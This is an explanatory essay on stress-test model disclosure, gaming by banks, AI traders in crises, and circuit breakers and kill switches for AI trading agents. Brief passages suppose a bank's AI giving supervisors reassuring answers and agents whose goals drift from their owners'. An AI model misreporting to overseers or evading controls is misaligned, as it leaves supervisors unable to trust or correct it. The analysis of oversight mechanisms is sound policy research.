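When banks are all short of capital, each one's loan sales make the others' position worse. Suppose each bank short of capital sells $10 billion of office loans, and every $10 billion sold lowers the loans' price by 0.1%. If the regulator uses one model, all ten banks fall short and sell $100 billion, and the $500 billion they still hold loses another $5 billion. If it uses ten models, five banks fall short, total sales are half as large, the further loss is $1.75 billion, and the five sound banks may be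 willing to buy.

Gaming also makes the single model worse on average. If two kinds of loan will each lose 10%, but the supervisor's model predicts 7% for one and 13% for the other, the errors cancel out for a bank that holds equal amounts of each. But a bank that knows the estimates can hold only the first kind, which leaves it with enough capital for a 7% loss when it will lose 10%.

The example overstates the benefit of separate models. Banks benefit from low estimates of their own risk, so their errors may all lean in the same direction. Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared US banks' risk estimates for loans they shared and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. This is a good reason for a supervisor to have its own model.

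### Should banks see the models?

For years the Fed published only a broad description of its stress test models. In 2019 it began to disclose some equations and to show how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios, but it kept the rest secret. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, had warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks take risks the test did not capture well.

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) gave what they believe was the first formal analysis of this choice. In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset that always pays $1 and a risky one that pays $2 in normal times but less than $1 in a crisis. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only an estimate. If the estimate is below a pass mark, the regulator makes the bank switch to the safe asset, and the bank bears a cost, such as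 a fall in its share price.

Suppose, for illustration, that a crisis has a 20% chance of happening, and that a bank with the risky asset would then cause $3.50 of damage to others. The bank always prefers the risky asset, because its expected gain is 60 cents plus a fifth of the asset's value in a crisis. The expected damage to others is 70 cents, so society gains only if the asset is worth more than 50 cents in a crisis.

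If the regulator reveals that its estimate is above the pass mark, the bank buys the asset even if it knows the crisis value is 20 cents. Secrecy makes the bank more careful. If failing the test costs the bank $1 and an asset this poor has a 10% chance of passing, the bank expects to lose 84 cents by buying it (0.1 × $0.64 − 0.9 × $1), so it chooses the safe asset.

Secrecy can also discourage a bank from investing in a good asset. An asset worth 55 cents in a crisis would benefit society slightly, but if it has a 55% chance of passing the test, the bank expects to lose 6 cents and doesn't invest. The regulator can solve this by making the test easier. If the chance of passing rises to 60%, the bank expects to gain 3 cents.

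Leitner and Williams prove that keeping the regulator's model secret is always better than fully disclosing it if the regulator can set the pass mark freely. The result can reverse if very different banks share one pass mark, because a test easy enough for the most cautious bank lets the most reckless one gamble. Partial disclosure can do better than either secrecy or full disclosure. Leitner and Williams (2023) say in the published version of their paper, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, that this may happen when banks have a large appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls are not very costly.

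The theory includes only one bank, so it is a better guide to gaming than to convergence. Leitner and Williams discuss convergence as an extension in Duke University's summary *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), suggesting that the Fed's hypothetical portfolios could become benchmarks that too many banks copy. Keeping the equations secret may not prevent this convergence. In *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification*, Dogra and Rhee (2017) argue that publishing the results is enough to make banks choose portfolios that the regulator considers safe.

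### Fair notice and stale models

The first argument for publishing the stress test formula is fairness. The test sets a legal requirement worth billions of dollars, and a bank that can't see the formula can't plan for the requirement or challenge a mistake. Guynn, a banking lawyer, argued in 2019 that much of what critics call gaming is "indistinguishable from compliance", like driving just under the speed limit. The comparison works when the test correctly treats an asset as safe, because a bank that holds more of it is doing what the supervisor wants, but not when the bank holds more because the test is wrong.

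Publication could help correct such errors, because academics, investors and rival banks could check the equations. Aiken and colleagues expect this to improve the models, though they also list monoculture and delayed updates among the drawbacks.

Opponents of disclosure point to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bought mortgages. Their regulator published its stress test in full, as the law required. The test "failed spectacularly", according to Frame, Gerardi and Willen's *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013). It never showed how short of capital the companies were, and the government had to take them over in 2008. A later version of the paper, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator had left the model's equations and parameters unchanged for as long as the rule was in force. Money and Banking's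 *Transparent stress tests?* quotes Frame, Gerardi and Willen's suggestion that the duty to disclose may have been one reason.

A secret model would also have failed if nobody had updated it. The episode is therefore a warning about slow revision more than about publication, but a rule that requires public comment before each large change could make the model public and also slow its revision.

### What the Fed proposed and what it adopted

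The Fed announced in December 2024 that it would revise its bank stress test, and banking groups sued it that month to obtain more disclosure. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said she was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit to make the board act, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). She complained of limited transparency, large swings from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal.

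In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish every model's equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, along with the alternatives staff had considered. Each autumn it would also publish the next scenario for at least 30 days of public comment. It would seek comment before using any model change that could move any bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by 0.1. A new default model that raised the rate in the earlier example from 10% to 12% would move the ratio by 0.8 points, four times the single-bank threshold. The proposal defined a model change as a new model or a conceptual change to an existing one, so the Fed could apparently still make routine updates with new data without seeking comment.

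Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the proposals. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would buy assets whose risk the models understate and use temporary hedges they could not sustain in a crisis. They would also neglect their own risk models, creating what he called a "model monoculture". He expected comments to push estimates only downward, because banks would object to those that were too high and ignore those that were too low. The Fed could not take the models back if publication proved to be a mistake.

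Barr also said that the new models for credit, market and operational losses that came with the proposals would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, equivalent to roughly $115 billion. Fed staff expected little overall effect on requirements, largely because a new revenue model would offset the difference. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relies on the banks' own estimates, and the banks would have reason to make them more optimistic.

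In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted that year's scenarios but kept the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. It had received only five comments on the scenarios, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. That is few for a reform that depends on outside scrutiny, although the models were open to comment separately. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that frozen buffers would no longer reflect the banks' current risks.

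The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules stayed close to the proposals, according to a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Fed will invite comments every year on scenarios and material model changes. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results, and it expects the changes to cut yearly swings in requirements by about half. Barr again dissented.

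### Are results predictable, and have portfolios converged?

Results were fairly predictable even when the models were secret. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 test were almost perfectly correlated with those in the 2014 test. Results could still be volatile, as the banks complained. If three banks have projected losses of 2%, 3% and 4% one year and 3%, 4.5% and 6% the next, the correlation is perfect even though every bank's losses have risen by half. A bank can therefore learn which of its assets the test projects low losses for without being able to predict its exact buffer.

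Some evidence also points to convergence. Falk Bräuning and José Fillat of the Boston Fed found that large US banks' portfolios had become more similar since the tests began, and that banks with poor results moved their portfolios towards those of banks with good results. Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found that tested banks cut lending, especially to riskier borrowers. Both findings fit the theory, but new liquidity rules and low interest rates affected the same banks in the same years. The tests are also partly meant to move banks away from risky loans. Neither study isolates the harmful kind of convergence, which is towards assets whose risk the models understate.

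Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that the 2026 test produced the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital since the Fed changed the system in 2020. The results don't show how much of this was due to safer banks, milder models or a milder scenario, though Barr had described the proposed 2026 scenario as relatively mild.

Publishing the models makes it possible to measure gaming. Only banks with buffers above the 2.5% floor gain from holding assets on which the models project small losses. If those banks increase their holdings of such assets faster than banks at the floor after October 2025, and the two groups' holdings had moved together before then, gaming is the likely reason. The Fed already collects detailed loan data from both groups. The effect may take time to appear because the freeze on buffers weakened the incentive in 2026.

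### When AI investors respond faster than the authorities

The Fed takes months to run its test, but a crisis among AI traders could be over in minutes. In the 2025 version of *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann model a market in which investors decide whether to run or stay. A crisis occurs if the share who run reaches θ, the resilience of the financial system. Staying costs c, for example to finance a position, and pays b if there is no crisis. AI investors who try to run always get out in time, while human investors succeed with probability p. If a fraction μ of investors are AI systems, a crisis occurs whenever θ is below

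θ* = (c/b) × ((1 − μ)p + μ)

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The threshold is 0.3 if all investors are human, 0.4 if half are AI systems and 0.5 if all are AI systems. A financial system with a resilience of 0.35 survives in the first case and fails in the other two, even though AI investors in this version have the same information and aims as people. If the AI investors have more accurate private information, the threshold stays the same, but runs become all-or-nothing.

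The formula has no term for the authorities, but Danielsson and Uthemann go on to argue that central banks should commit in advance to lend automatically. If AI systems can predict that a central bank will step in after a price fall of a given size, they gain nothing by coordinating on a strategy that pays off only after a larger one.

Their formula illustrates why speed and credibility matter. Suppose half the investors are AI systems and emergency loans make it cheaper to stay, cutting c/b from 0.5 to 0.4. The threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.32, so the financial system with a resilience of 0.35 survives. But the crisis still happens if investors think there is only an even chance that the loans will arrive, which puts the threshold at 0.36, or if the loans are announced after investors have decided.

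Firms can exploit a central bank's public commitment to step in, just as they can exploit a published stress test. A firm that knows exactly when the central bank will act can borrow more and leave it to bear the worst losses. Policymakers often keep their plans vague for this reason, but an AI trader may then pull its money out during a crisis that the central bank would have stopped.

### Why supervisory AI may fail in a crisis

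Danielsson and Uthemann also want the authorities to build their own AI systems. Supervisors already use AI for narrower tasks. For example, the European Central Bank's Athena tool helps its staff search and compare documents about banks. Danielsson worries that success at such tasks will lead supervisors to trust AI with decisions for which it has little relevant experience.

Like the banks' own risk models, supervisory AI would have few past crises to learn from. The data also leave out how governments and central banks will respond next time, partly because officials stay deliberately vague and partly because they have not decided yet, so more training would not reveal the answer. Danielsson and Uthemann call this problem "AI wrong-way risk" because the system is least reliable when the decision matters most.

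The argument is strongest for predicting when a crisis will happen and how it will unfold. It is weaker for identifying fragile institutions, because crises share basic causes, including high leverage and a rush for liquid assets, as Danielsson and Uthemann themselves say. They cite research in which machine learning predicted past crises better than older methods. LLMs can also reason about an unfamiliar situation from a description, as DeepSeek's model did when it worked out the break-even point in the redemption game. A supervisor could reasonably use AI to search for concentrated positions and leave the decision to rescue a bank to people.

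Danielsson and Uthemann propose linking the authorities' AI systems directly to those of private firms. The authority would ask how each firm would respond to a planned step, add up the answers, report the total back to the firms, and ask again until the answers stopped changing (a fixed point). The Bank of England did something similar by hand in an exercise with about 50 firms, which ended in 2024 after two rounds of questions. The proposal would also address a gap that Barr sees in the Fed's stress test, which leaves out the effect of several large banks getting into trouble at once. However, a bank's AI system trained to keep capital requirements low could learn to give reassuring answers.

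### A check that shares the blind spot

Suppose a bank's AI system and its supervisor's AI system each miss a dangerous concentration of loans 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time. If the systems are copies of one model and always agree, both miss it 10% of the time. In that last case the supervisor's check adds nothing, but the bank and the supervisor might still be reassured by the agreement.

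Using two different suppliers would not guarantee independent errors, since measured correlations among different LLMs' errors range from about 0.4 to more than 0.9. The supervisor may also have little choice of supplier. Danielsson and Uthemann think authorities are unlikely to build advanced AI themselves and will probably rely on partnerships with private companies, which may supply the banks too.

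A bank that uses the same model as its supervisor can also learn most of what it would learn from full disclosure. It could run a thousand versions of a loan portfolio or risk report through its own copy and submit the one that raised the fewest concerns. The bank wouldn't need to lie, and the supervisor might see only the final version. To prevent this, the supervisor could keep its instructions and some of its data secret, but the bank could still discover the model's general weaknesses.

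Danielsson and Uthemann recommend federated learning, in which firms train a model on their private data and share only the resulting parameters. This protects customers' data and lets a supervisor learn from every bank. But if the banks then use the shared parameters for their own decisions, they create the "risk monoculture" that Danielsson and Uthemann warn about in the same paper. It would be safer for only the supervisor to use the combined model.

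### What authorities are trying to measure

Supervisors can't judge any of this without knowing which models firms use. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published a report on monitoring AI. It set out indicators that authorities could use to track how widely firms had adopted AI and four kinds of weakness: reliance on a few outside suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyberattacks, and poor models, data or oversight. For suppliers, the main questions were how critical a service was, how many firms depended on it and how easily they could replace it. Most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked common definitions and comparable data. The FSB held a further consultation on AI in June 2026.

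A list of AI suppliers is a poor substitute for a measure of correlated behaviour, though it is easier to collect. Banks that share an LLM may use it for unrelated tasks, and different LLMs may make the same mistakes. Danielsson and Uthemann propose a register of every AI system that firms use for critical functions. A supervisor could then give those systems the same invented scenarios, as Ross and colleagues did with seven LLMs, and calculate how many independent models the industry effectively has.

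### Rival models and challenger teams

A shared model has advantages. If every bank used its own, the supervisor couldn't tell whether a low capital requirement reflected safe loans or a model that understated the risk. A shared model is also cheaper, and it gives a smaller bank the same quality of analysis as a large one. With AI, a supervisor could test one system thoroughly instead of testing fifty superficially. These are strong reasons to keep one model as a yardstick, but supervisors can still use others alongside it.

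The Fed's new rules will add a little diversity by testing banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks each year and counting only the larger loss. A bank then gains only from positions that look safe under both shocks. This second shock helps protect against a badly chosen scenario, but if the Fed calculates both losses with the same models, it doesn't protect against an error in those models.

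A rival model would address such errors if it differed enough from the main model. Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are worth only 1.25 independent ones, while at a correlation of 0.3 they are worth 1.9. A second team using the same data and methods would add little. The supervisor would also have to decide how to combine the models' results. Using the highest projected loss makes gaming harder but raises requirements, even if each model is right on average. Using the average keeps requirements steadier, but banks could look for assets whose risk the average understates. It may be better to set the requirement with the main model and investigate when the models disagree widely.

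Before the Fed adopts a new version of the model, a challenger team could also test it as a bank would, using an AI system to search for the portfolio with the highest return per dollar of required capital. If the search put most of the money into office loans, the team would check the model's estimate for office loans first. The team wouldn't need to predict a crisis to use this method, and banks can run the same search once the Fed publishes the model.

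Another option is to publish several models and choose one at random each year, after banks have reported their holdings. Banks would know all the models but couldn't tailor their portfolios to any one of them. But requirements would swing more from year to year. Banks sued to prevent such swings, and the Fed's two-year average is meant to reduce them.

American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reports that Barr favours higher minimum capital combined with non-binding stress tests, whose results would not set capital requirements. The Fed could then change its models and scenarios quickly, and banks would have less to gain from gaming them. Banks would still have a reason to favour assets with low risk weights, the fixed percentages that determine how much capital each type of asset requires. Those weights are also a single model of risk, and regulators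 change them much less often than the Fed has changed its stress test.

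## Circuit breakers and proposed kill switches for AI agents

Exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move beyond a set limit, to stop a crash that is already under way. US exchanges adopted them in 1988, after the Brady Commission recommended them in its report on the 1987 crash. A pause gives investors time to find out why prices are falling and buyers time to raise cash. It also lets trading firms check whether a price is real or one of their programs has gone wrong.

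All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. These pauses don't apply near the end of the day. If the fall reaches 20%, the exchanges close for the day. Single shares have a separate rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, which exchanges phased in from 2013 in response to the 2010 flash crash. Shares in large companies normally can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share stays at its limit for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. The pause that steadied E-mini futures during the flash crash lasted only five seconds.

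Halting trading in some securities can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. These funds hold baskets of shares, and traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. That morning many shares had paused or not yet opened, so traders could not tell what the baskets were worth and bought less. The prices of some funds then fell far below the value of their holdings, which set off more pauses.

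### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four trading days.

| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading pauses | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
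| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | About 1:33 p.m. | About 9:59 a.m. |

On the Thursday, investors could trade for only about 15 minutes in total. That evening the securities regulator suspended the rule. Its spokesman said the breaker had produced a "magnet effect", in which some investors sold early because a halt was near, but had not been the main cause of the falls.

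Investors had other reasons to sell that week. A survey of manufacturers was weak, the yuan was falling, and a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end. Shares also kept falling after the breaker was suspended, and the index lost about 5% on 11 January and 6% on 26 January. But the loss didn't reach 7% on either day, whereas on 7 January it grew from 5% to 7% within about two minutes of trading. This suggests that the breaker sped up the fall, but there are too few days to compare to prove it.

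The design made a rush to sell more likely. The index had fallen by more than 5% on around ten days in 2015, so the first threshold was within the market's normal range. The second was only two percentage points further down, and crossing it stopped investors from trading until the next day. Chinese rules also prevented investors from selling shares on the day they bought them, so anyone who bought after the pause risked a further fall overnight.

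### The magnet effect

Suppose a fund has to raise cash by the end of the day. Selling everything now instead of gradually costs it an extra 0.5%, but if it sells gradually and a circuit breaker halts trading before it finishes, it has to borrow at a cost of 3%. The fund should sell now if it thinks the chance of a halt is above one in six (0.5/3). Its sale pushes the index closer to the circuit breaker's threshold, which gives other funds more reason to sell, so a forecast of a halt can be self-fulfilling.

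The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam formalized this argument in 1994. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and three co-authors later added leverage. Investors with borrowed money can't reduce their positions while the market is closed, so they sell beforehand, and more cautious investors buy only at lower prices. In their model, a circuit breaker raises volatility near the threshold and makes the market more likely to reach it.

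The evidence is mixed on whether trading speeds up as prices near a limit, known as the magnet effect. On 27 October 1997, US exchanges halted trading for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points. The Dow reached the next threshold, 550 points, 24 minutes after trading resumed, and the exchanges closed early. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found that traders had hurried their trades ahead of the closure. In Taiwan, which limited daily price changes to 7%, David Cho and colleagues found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but they found only weak signs of this near the lower one. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction, so traders had less reason to hurry because they could soon trade again.

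The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. These halts are a poor test of the magnet effect, because on the first three days the index fell 7% within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight. Only the 18 March halt, shortly before 1 p.m., followed hours of trading. The market closed 12% down on 16 March, one percentage point short of the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But its members had helped to run the system, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

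A good test must separate the magnet effect from ordinary momentum, since a market that has fallen 6% is more likely to reach 7% than one that has fallen 2%, with or without a breaker. Researchers could compare how fast prices move just above a threshold with their speed at the same level on similar days when the threshold was different.

### The Bank of England's questions and its November assessment

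On 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that AI agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their goals drift from those their owners set. She suggested exploring guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could restrict or halt trading across a market if AI models malfunctioned and caused a crash. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public-policy goals, and whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough. She raised these ideas as questions for research, including the simulations in Project Logos, rather than as proposed rules. Breeden doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes.

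Public-policy goals would change what an agent is trained to maximise. Suppose that selling a portfolio at once earns a client $100,000 more than selling it gradually but costs other investors $300,000 by pushing prices down. An agent would sell gradually if it weighted other investors' losses at more than a third of its client's gains. But a client would earn more with an agent that ignored those losses, so the goal would probably have to be compulsory. The agent would also have to estimate how much its sales move prices in a crash, which it can't do reliably from past data.

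On 26 November the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of agents. The report's summary presents growing AI capabilities mainly as a cyber and operational threat. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee sees only limited use of agents in systemically important functions so far, but wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. The Committee also warned that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended.

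In April the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee, in its *response to tsc inquiry report on ai in financial services*, that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". According to Business Quarter, a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 80% of respondents used agents to support human decisions, 46% let agents act within set restrictions, and only 2% gave them broad autonomy. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. About 100 firms completed the survey, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that regulators have some time to test safeguards before agents trade widely.

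### AI wealth managers that sell together

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI agents that manage portfolios for large numbers of ordinary clients. The agents trade 20 large US shares, whose underlying returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022. Each agent uses one of a few AI models to help form its views on the shares, and separate automatic rules limit its client's risk. Half the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve them after the client has lost 15%. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market.

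However many clients the agents serve, their views are worth only a limited number of independent ones:

1 / ((1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H))

Here h, which Kohli sets at 0.4, is the share of the variation in views that comes from the client's own circumstances. A share ρ of the rest is common to all models, and its value of 0.48 comes from Ross and colleagues' experiment with seven LLMs. H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same AI provider. One provider has about 80% of chatbot use, which makes H 0.66 and the effective number of independent investors 2.0. Even if every client used a different provider, that number would rise only to 3.5.

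The paper also derives a liquidation multiplier, which works like the Value-at-Risk spiral. If each 1% fall in prices causes sales that lower prices by another κ (kappa) percent, the total fall is

initial fall / (1 − κ)

With κ at 0.5, a 2% fall grows to 4%, and at 0.8 it grows to 10%. κ rises with the agents' share of the market, and once it reaches 1 the fall has no limit. But this formula assumes that prices fall in proportion to sales. In the main simulation, doubling the sales increases the price fall by only about 40%, so the spirals die out. Even in a harsher version, where price effects were proportional, every client had risk rules and agents managed 20% of the market, the estimated κ reached only 0.06. The damage in the simulation therefore came mostly from agents selling at the same time, and much less from their reactions to one another's sales.

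Kohli found that, in the main version, the agents' own trades pushed the index down by more than 1.4% over five days only 1% of the time. The table shows how much various changes raised or lowered that 1.4% figure.

| Change | Effect on the extreme fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | About 0 |
| Much more personalised views (h = 0.8) | +6% |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | Up to +12% |
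| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' trading when it surges | −35% |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Diversifying the agents' views didn't help because agents acting on those views mostly move money between shares. If a thousand agents all prefer Visa to IBM, they buy Visa and sell IBM, and the index hardly moves. If their risk rules all respond to the same jump in volatility, they sell both. Varying the rules' settings makes some agents sell earlier and others later. The three successful changes had no measurable cost to clients. With all three in place, the cap applied on 0.7% of days, compared with 15% when it was the only safeguard.

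Diversity among providers did help when only one failed. A false signal that reached only one provider's clients lowered the index by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same signal reached every provider, the index fell by about 1.2% in both cases.

Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents added. Agents with 10% of the market would have deepened the fall of early 2020 by about 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three changes. They did not deepen the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, because they had sold early and bought back before the bottom. These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The agents follow programmed rules and are not LLMs, and no other investors try to profit from their predictable sales. The result on diversity also assumes that the agents' views are mostly about which shares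 to prefer, so it does not cover a headline that makes every agent want to sell the same share.

### How many LLM agents can crash a share?

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, simulated such a headline. They first showed three LLMs a range of market situations and recorded how often each model bought, sold or held 300 shares. After a single unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities, versions of DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and a version of GPT sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

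The researchers then put up to 800 agents with these habits into a market for a single stock whose underlying value stays at $100. Each agent decides every four minutes, but not all at the same time. When the price is below $100, other traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of the gap. Each share sold lowers the price by 0.04 cents, or by up to five times as much when the market is volatile. The researchers count a price fall of at least 5% as a crash.

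On its own, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents in the market, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The 200 agents together held 60,000 shares. A program that sold twice that many over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%, because the other traders had more time to buy.

These results are for a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, 1,000 agents caused a crash in at most 24% of runs, but 1,500 agents did so in every run. Agents could also worsen a crash they had not started. A large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, which tended to sell once they had lost money. When these agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell 35.9%.

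Wang and Saxena tested several safeguards. The table shows the average largest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Agents act on news only if a second source confirms it | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Each agent stops trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents' new orders freeze for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |

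Limit Up-Limit Down never paused trading after the fake headline in runs with 200 or 400 agents. Its limits are based on the average price over the past five minutes, so they fall as the price falls. If a share drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, its five-minute average is $96.80. The lower limit is then about $91.96, still below the $92 price, so trading continues.

The market was safer when agents stopped trading at their loss limits. When they sold their shares instead, one agent's sale pushed others past their limits, and 400 of 450 shocks led to a fall of more than half. Selling at a loss limit is a crude form of portfolio insurance, which failed in 1987 for the same reason.

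Mixing the three LLMs hardly helped, as 200 agents still caused a crash in 92% of runs after the headline. Spreading the agents' trades over time helped more. When each agent made decisions on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. In both simulations, changing when agents sell can reduce crashes more than changing which model they use, but only up to a point.

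Both simulations leave out the magnet effect. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules, and Wang and Saxena recorded the LLMs' choices without telling them that a freeze might come. A real agent that knew the trigger might sell just before it was reached. A freeze that covers only AI agents would leave people and ordinary programs free to trade, so they could short a share when they expected the AI agents trading it to sell.

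### What a kill switch would need

A kill switch cancels a program's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. EU rules already require firms that use trading algorithms to have one, but having one is not always enough. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders over about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Staff who didn't understand the fault made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers that were working properly.

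A market-wide switch for AI agents would first require a way to identify their orders. EU transaction reports identify the algorithm responsible for a trade, but the code doesn't show whether the algorithm contains an LLM, or whether many other firms use the same one. Business Quarter says firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Even full records wouldn't show when a person placed an order because a chatbot recommended it. A switch based on labels would also give firms a reason to have an employee click "approve" on every trade, so that the orders count as human.

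Someone also has to decide when to halt the agents. A firm knows its own agents best but loses money by stopping them while its rivals keep trading. An exchange can act within seconds but sees only the orders on its own market, while a regulator can see more but is usually slower. An automatic trigger acts quickly, but it has to distinguish a fault from real news. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the freeze did little harm after real bad news, but it caused false alarms. In an hour with no shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times, because the Gemini agents' own purchases moved the price.

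Stopping every AI agent also stops the ones that are buying, which can widen the gap between sell orders and buy orders. Suppose that in a falling market the agents place orders to sell $60 million of shares a minute and buy $30 million, while everyone else places orders to sell $30 million and buy $20 million. Sell orders exceed buy orders by $40 million, and stopping the agents cuts the gap to $10 million. If the agents instead try to sell $40 million and buy $50 million, while everyone else tries to sell $50 million and buy $20 million, stopping the agents widens the gap from $20 million to $30 million. In 2010 prices collapsed partly because many firms that normally quoted prices had switched off their programs. The simulated freeze could not show this danger, because the traders who bought below $100 were not AI agents and stayed in the market.

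A switch that blocked only sales would still let agents buy, but those that buy only to resell minutes later would stop. A leveraged fund whose agent couldn't sell would still have to meet its margin calls, and its lenders may seize the shares and sell them.

If the agents all resume at the same moment after a halt, their delayed sales will arrive together, much as sales did when China's market reopened after its 15-minute pauses. An exchange could readmit them in random order over several minutes, which would give buyers time to absorb each batch. But the last agents readmitted would sell at the lowest prices, so their owners would have more reason to sell before the next halt.
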